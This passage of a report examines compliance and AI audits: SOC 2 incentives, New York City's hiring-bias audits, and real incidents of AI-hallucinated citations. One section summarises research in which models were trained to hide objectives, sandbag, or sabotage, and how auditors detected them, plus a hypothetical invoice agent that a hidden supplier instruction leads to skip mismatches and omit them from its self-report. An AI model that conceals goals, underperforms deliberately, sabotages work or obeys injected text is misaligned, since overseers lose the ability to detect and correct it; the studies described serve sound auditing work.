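- The vendor fixes a deadline without regard to how much testing the auditor thinks necessary.
- The auditor has to pay the vendor for access to evidence.
- A contract forbids the auditor to criticise the vendor, which could stop it from telling the client about a fault.

Promising clients a "100% pass rate" may also break advertising rules, and auditors are responsible for what vendors promise on their behalf. Where safeguards cannot reduce a significant threat, the auditor has to decline or end the work.

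The AICPA enforces its standards partly through peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm examine a selection of its work. A reviewer who reads a single templated report may notice nothing wrong. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* therefore advises reviewers who see signs of elevated risk to select several engagements, often about five, and compare them. If identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests show that a firm did not tailor its work to each client, those engagements are "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality controls or have an outsider review its finished work.

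This should work well against a firm that copies every report, since any two would match, but less well against one that copies only some. If half of a firm's reports came from one template, a random sample of five would include at least two of those reports 81% of the time. If a fifth did, that would fall to 26%.

### Why superficial audits sell

In all these schemes, the organisation pays for any audit and can usually choose its auditor. Listed companies also pay for the audits of their accounts, but the PCAOB inspects those auditors and investors can sue. Oversight of SOC 2 work depends more on peer review, state boards and buyers who read the reports.

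Suppose a supplier can get a careful audit for $30,000 or a superficial one for $6,000, and hopes to win 20 customers who would each bring $10,000 in profit. The superficial audit saves $24,000, which equals the profit from 2.4 customers. Ignoring lawsuits and later scandals, the supplier earns more with the superficial audit if fewer than 12% of buyers would read the report and reject it. The superficial audit is probably also faster, so the supplier can start selling sooner. A buyer who reads reports carefully gives suppliers a reason to choose better audits, which helps other buyers too, but has to do all the reading alone, so most buyers have an incentive to leave it to somebody else.

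Evidence about buyers' habits is mostly anecdotal. DeepDelver's employer found that quite a few large customers never looked at its report, but it lost several deals because stricter customers asked for the evidence behind it. DeepDelver's account of the sale also fits an incentive to compete on price. By that account, after the buyer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut its price for SOC 2 from $15,000 to $6,000 and included a second certification and a penetration test (a simulated attack on the buyer's systems). Delve's denial of the allegations ends with an advertisement that its customers "close deals quicker".

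The critics have commercial interests too. The accountants who warn against cheap, fast audits sell slower and more expensive ones, and Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers. A short audit of a small company with simple systems can be sound, so speed alone doesn't show that an audit is poor, but it is a reason to ask how the auditor reached the result.

AIUC-1 changes the incentives somewhat, because its owner arranges insurance for certified agents and so has a reason to want accurate tests. But if other insurers paid most of the claims, the owner could still gain by certifying more agents.

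### When automation improves an audit

Vendors reply that their software makes audits cheaper and the evidence better. They have a good case when the auditor tests that evidence independently. If a supplier has 300 laptops and six are unencrypted, an auditor who inspects 25 at random has a 59% chance of missing all six, whereas software that reads every laptop's settings will find them.

Like the cloud audit tools, though, the software checks only what somebody has connected to it, so the auditor should compare its list of laptops with purchasing records and repeat the check on a few machines. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) gives the same warning about databases. The gap is real, although KPMG has an interest in stressing the auditor's role because it sells SOC 2 audits.

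A vendor can collect evidence, such as settings, and help its client describe the system without harming the audit. The auditor has to judge that evidence, which includes choosing the tests and writing the results. Delve's decision to halt automation in audit workflows at least moved the company towards separating these roles.

### How to read a report or certificate

The insurer could check its model supplier's report in five steps. The same steps apply to certificates, but a certificate is usually only a page or two, so the buyer has to ask for the documents behind it.

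1. Scope. Find the exact service, location and legal entity that the report covers. A report on the supplier's consumer chatbot may not cover the interface that the insurer rents. The supplier's cloud host is often excluded and needs a report of its own. SOC 2 reports also list controls that the customer has to operate, such as removing its own former staff, and the auditor's conclusions assume that the customer does so. For ISO/IEC 42001, the insurer should check the statement of applicability for controls that the supplier left out.
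2. Period. Check whether the report is Type I or Type II, and when the period ended. A report for January to June shows nothing about a model that the supplier introduced in September. Suppliers sometimes fill the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but this is the supplier's own claim and no auditor has tested it.
3. Exceptions. Read the auditor's opinion first, to see whether it is qualified, and then every control that failed a test. A report with a few well-explained exceptions can be more informative than a spotless one. If the auditor found that two of 40 former employees kept their access for a week, the insurer learns that somebody looked, and can ask what the supplier did about it. "Could not be tested" is not a pass.
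4. Tests performed. For the controls that matter most, see whether the auditor inspected records or repeated the check, or only asked staff. KPMG also warns against a "test of one". A single security alert proves that the alarm system works, but not that anyone dealt with the alerts throughout the period. For an AI system, look for tests of its answers, and if there are none, treat its accuracy as unknown.
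5. The auditor's standing. Look up the firm's licence with the state board and ask for its latest peer review. For an ISO certificate, confirm the certification body's accreditation. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from a security advisory firm, suggests asking about "AICPA accreditation" too, but the Journal of Accountancy gives "AICPA-approved" as an example of a misstated credential. More useful are IANS's questions about the auditor's business ties to the software vendor and how many clients it audits a year. If five examiners with 1,800 working hours each sign 1,000 reports a year, they spend nine hours on each. The AICPA now treats the hours spent on SOC 2 work as a risk factor in peer review, according to the contents list of the AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026).

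If the insurer has reports from the same auditor on several suppliers, it can also compare them, as a peer reviewer would. The reports may describe a control in the same words, but test results that depend on events at each company should differ.

IANS advises companies to pick five to ten of their own published security claims at random and check that current evidence exists for each. If a supplier handles customers' conversations, the insurer could also write into the contract a right to check the supplier's claims this way. If a fifth of the claims lacked evidence, ten random checks would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them.

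## Whether audits find real failures

The insurer can learn from a careful reading of a supplier's report what an auditor tested, but not how many faults the auditor missed. To judge whether audits work, one needs to know what share of real faults auditors find, how many of the faults they report are real, and how much warning they give before a fault does harm.

### Measuring an audit

Suppose a company has 200 AI systems, of which 20 are faulty. Auditors flag 30 systems, and 12 of those are truly faulty.

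| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Cleared | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The auditors found 12 of the 20 faulty systems (60%). They flagged 30 systems in all, so 40% of their flags were correct. Of the 170 systems they cleared, 8 were faulty (4.7%), roughly half the 10% rate across all 200 systems.

As with LLM judges, overall accuracy is misleading. The auditors judged 87% of the systems correctly, but clearing every system without checking it would have scored 90%. The rarer faults are, the smaller the share of alarms that are correct. If only 20 of 2,000 systems were faulty and the auditors caught faults and raised false alarms at the same rates, they would flag 12 faulty systems and 198 sound ones, so fewer than 6% of their alarms would be correct.

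The time gained can also be measured. Suppose a faulty document update costs the insurer's customers $2,000 a day from March 1, and complaints would expose the fault on May 30. Auditors who report it on March 31 gain 60 days and save customers $120,000 if the insurer acts at once. Auditors who report it on June 15 have found a real fault, but they save customers nothing because complaints have already exposed it.

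### Estimating what auditors missed

Outside an experiment, nobody has a full list of a system's faults. One way to estimate the total is to have two teams examine the same system separately:

total faults ≈ faults found by team A × faults found by team B ÷ faults found by both

If one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that the teams work independently. Teams that use the same checklist tend to miss the same faults, which makes the estimate too low. Similarly, Governance-as-Code matched all 12 findings of a manual audit, but that doesn't show how many faults both methods missed.

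Researchers can also plant faults and count how many the auditors find, or wait for incidents and review what earlier checks had reported. The evidence so far comes from all these approaches, and each has its own bias.

### New York City's mandatory bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of automated tools that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test each tool, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. Most of these tools score or sort people and are not generative AI, so the law's results are better evidence about mandatory audits than about how well auditors can examine a chatbot.

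The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 80 of 200 men advance (40%) and 60 of 200 women do (30%), the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has still complied.

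Few employers published audits or notices in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover it, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, so Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

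Published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them.

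Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get unfavourable results. If all 50 employers with good results publish them but only five of the others do, about 9% of the published audits will be unfavourable, even though half of all the audits were.

### What the published audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published by early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count of nine in 386, because each audit contains many ratios and needs only one low ratio to be included in the 53%. The audits revealed possible problems, though a low ratio alone does not prove discrimination.

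However, many of the audits could not have detected much bias. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so such an audit would look reassuring even if the real tool rejected every woman. About 16% of the audit reports used some form of test data instead of real applicants' records. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

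Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *a* known applicants advanced, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

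The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and none advanced, while the upper limit assumes that they all belong to the group and all advanced. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. The women's true selection rate could be from 30% to 63%, so the ratio could be from 0.6 to 1.27.

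Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share would be 28%. The second figure is more realistic, but people who decline to state their race or sex may differ from those who state it.

The researchers also found identical results in audits that different employers had published, as DeepDelver did in Delve's draft reports. There could be an innocent explanation, which is that the audits used data pooled from several employers. But a job applicant who reads one of these audits cannot tell whether it describes the employer's own use of the tool.

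### When state auditors checked the city's work

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's staff then examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the Comptroller's December 2025 report.

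If all 17 potential violations were real and included the one the city found, the city had found about 6% of them. But the 17 are violations, not companies, and one company could account for several. The city did not commit to investigating them all, so how many were real is unknown. Even if only five were, the city would have missed at least four.

The 32 companies were also an unusual group. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers published the results. Neither review could show how many other employers should have had an audit but did not. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells such audits and gains from stricter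 enforcement.

DLA Piper reports that the department did not follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology experts. An auditor would say the control did not operate, although it may have been well designed.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The lack of evidence is a weak argument because the city relied mainly on complaints, and 75% of the state auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department. Real complaints may have been lost in the same way. The city agreed to adopt ten of the state's 13 recommendations fully and one partly, including stronger reviews of published audits, but declined to study why it receives so few complaints.

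### Hidden objectives planted in models

When researchers plant faults in a system, they know how many there are and what auditors should find. In March 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which its researchers trained a version of its Claude model to exploit 52 made-up biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate did not suit the dish. The researchers then trained the model to hide its objective.

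Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams with access to the model's weights (its internal numbers) and sample training data identified the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not identify it.

Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a 25% chance that it would be the one with less access. But *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that access matters. It rebuilt the experiment with an openly available model, and simple tests from the outside again failed to uncover the objective. An insurer that rents its model has no more access than the fourth team did.

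Anthropic's original puzzle was hard for AI agents too. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and inspect the model's internals solved it in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The researchers had used the puzzle while developing the agent, which may have inflated the result. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

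*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent had 16 attempts to identify each model's hidden behaviour with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts.

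The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it reached 86.6% for one group of models trained on written descriptions of the behaviour. The benefit of the extra tools largely disappeared when models had been trained on examples of the behaviour and had stronger training in concealing it. The 58.0% therefore depends partly on the mix of models.

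*AuditBench* also measured only how many faults the agent found, not how many of its guesses were right. The agent could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was correct. If an auditor gave the insurer ten different theories about a system with one fault, the insurer would have to investigate at least nine wrong ones. And because every model had a planted behaviour, the test could not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

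### When auditors accuse harmless models

Two other studies included harmless models, with very different results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can. One team trained five models. Two sandbagged, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart.

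The auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, so they classified one of the five models correctly. Clearing all five would have classified three correctly. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models further, and they classified two of the five correctly.

The auditor did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless models. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours.

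The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 test conversations, and its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage. But in its overall reports it did not identify the other two models as saboteurs, and their average scores were similar to those of the harmless models. The researcher caught these two by reading the most suspicious conversations.

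| Test | Who looked | Planted faults found | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hidden objective | Four teams of researchers | By three of the four teams | None in the test |
| The same objective | One AI agent; many in parallel | In 13% of attempts; in 42% | None in the test |
| *AuditBench* | An AI agent with chat only; with the best extra tool | In 35.5% of attempts; in 58.0% | None in the test |
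| Sandbagging, first phase | A team of researchers | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sabotage | A researcher with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The last two results probably differ largely because of concealment. One team in the sandbagging game was actively trying to fool the other, whereas the saboteurs had learned to do harm but not to hide it.

The faults that most worry the insurer are closer to the second kind. If an assistant quotes last year's excess, the error is in plain view, so auditors should find it more easily than a secret objective. But the researchers in these games knew that something might be wrong with the models and had one kind of fault to look for. In a routine audit of dozens of controls, auditors give each possible fault much less attention.

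### Faults planted in documents

*When Knowledge Changes* (2026) comes closer to the insurer's problem. It tested systems that answer questions from documents. The test changes the documents and checks whether the answers change. An answer should stay the same if the edit only adds a typing error, but should change if the edit alters the relevant fact. This approach, called metamorphic testing, does not need a list of correct answers.

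In one test, the researchers edited a document that said a yoga studio had launched "virtual reality meditation classes", replacing the classes with a different offering. When they asked what the studio had launched, the system still gave the original answer, although the retrieved text now contradicted it.

Across five collections of questions, between 4.9% and 10.2% of the tests exposed a fault. These failure rates do not show how many faults the method missed. But the researchers made the changes at two points, before and after the software split the documents into passages. Of all the faults found at either point, only 12% to 45% were found at both, so a team that tested at only one point would have missed many.

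The insurer could do the same in a test copy of its assistant. It could raise the excess in one policy document from $250 to $400, ask about it in several ways, and check whether each reply follows the document.

An organisation could also plant faults to test how well its auditors find them. Before an audit, someone outside the audit team could put 20 known faults into the test copy, including outdated wording, an access right that is too broad and an approval missing from the logs. If the auditors find 14, their detection rate is 70%, though with so few faults the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Leaving some parts of the system untouched would show how often the auditors raise false alarms.

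### Who found the faults in three real incidents

In July 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm gave the Australian government a report, worth about $290,000, on a system for enforcing welfare rules. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, had alerted the media, and that Deloitte would refund part of the fee. A corrected version appeared in October.

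Looking up each reference before delivery should have caught these errors. Deloitte (2025) acknowledged in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The client also missed the errors before publication. Correspondence from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations includes a media enquiry citing an academic's concerns about "a significant number of errors".

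A similar failure happened at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell in 2026. The firm filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings with citations that AI had invented or got wrong, and it apologised to the judge on April 18, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). The opposing law firm had found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell had a policy on AI, compulsory training and a separate review of citations. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes the firm's explanation that staff had not followed the policy and that the review had missed the errors.

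An auditor who had read only Sullivan & Cromwell's policies might have judged its controls sound. To find the weakness, the auditor would have had to repeat the citation check on a sample of filings, or plant a false citation and see whether reviewers noticed it.

In the third incident, a technical control failed. Companies can set a policy that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an AI assistant, from processing emails and files labelled confidential. On January 21, 2026, customers first reported that Copilot was using such emails anyway. Microsoft traced the fault to a code error that affected items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft's notice is dated February 3.

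Underhill (2026) stresses in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that the labels and policies were in place. A tool that checked only the settings would have reported that the control was working. A behaviour test could have exposed the fault, but only if the tester had put a labelled email in every folder and asked Copilot to summarise each one, because a test of the inbox alone would have passed.

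| Incident | Check that should have caught it | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report | Looking up every reference and quotation before delivery | A university researcher |
| Sullivan & Cromwell's motion | Looking up every citation before filing | The opposing law firm |
| Microsoft's Copilot Chat | Requests for labelled emails in every folder, repeated after software changes | Customers |

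In each case, someone outside the responsible organisation found the fault. These incidents show which internal checks can fail, but not how often they do. If a firm's reviewers catch 95 of every 100 invented references, the public hears only about the other five.

They do show that some of the missing checks would have taken little effort. According to eMarketer's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*, the AI-detection company GPTZero examined a KPMG report and concluded that only five of its 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. If that is right, someone who checked two citations at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one bad one. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors because it sells software that detects them, but several organisations named in the KPMG report also disputed some of that report's findings.

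According to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*, EY Canada withdrew a report after similar suspicions and told the Financial Times that the report was not client work. Deloitte, KPMG and EY all examine other companies' controls. A client could reasonably ask how the firm checks AI-assisted work in its audits, although these errors do not discredit those audits, which follow different procedures.

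### Why outsiders may see more

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses an imaginary example to explain why independence can matter. An AI agent compares a company's invoices with its orders and deliveries, and reports any mismatch. In the weakest arrangement, the agent also writes a monthly statement about its own work. If an instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent skip a mismatch, the agent's statement will probably omit it too.

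A second agent from another vendor, with its own tools and access to the original invoices, would find a duplicate invoice by comparing the records itself. It might also ignore the hidden instruction. If each agent follows the instruction 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both follow it 1% of the time.

This argument is based on design and has no measurements to support it. Its last step is optimistic because models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judge models did.

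### Claimed and tested readiness

Surveys that ask organisations whether they are ready for an AI audit have the same weakness as the agent's monthly statement. All ten of the New South Wales agencies mentioned earlier could truthfully have answered that they had an AI register, although six of the registers left out the AI that the agencies had formally assessed.

After the students' search for Local Law 144 audits, the non-profit Consumer Reports emailed employers on behalf of Wright and colleagues. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. That may be true, but nobody outside those companies could examine their tools to check. Two others supplied audits that the search had missed.

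Users of a readiness survey should check who paid for it, how many organisations answered and whether anyone inspected their evidence. A company that sells compliance software may report low readiness because that helps its sales, and the organisations that answer may have a reason to exaggerate their own readiness.

### Checking audits against later events

Older kinds of audit raise the same problem. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found fabricated and false data from both regulated companies and their outside auditors. Those auditors could have reported high compliance without finding any real failures.

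Financial reporting offers a way to test auditors against later events. When a company restates its accounts, it admits that the earlier figures were wrong, and anyone can look up whether its report on internal control had warned of a weakness. If 30 of 100 companies that restated had given such a warning, the reports would have a detection rate of 30%. The share of warnings that were correct is harder to calculate, because a company that reports a weakness, fixes it and never has to restate would look like a false alarm even though its warning was correct.

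Comparing data breaches at certified and uncertified companies is even less reliable. If 2% of certified companies and 4% of others report a breach in a year, certification may have helped, or careful companies may be more likely to seek it. Certified companies may also monitor their systems better and so notice more of their breaches, which would make certification look less useful than it is. A fairer test would be to offer certification to a randomly chosen half of the applicants a year before the rest, and have the same outside team look for breaches in both groups.
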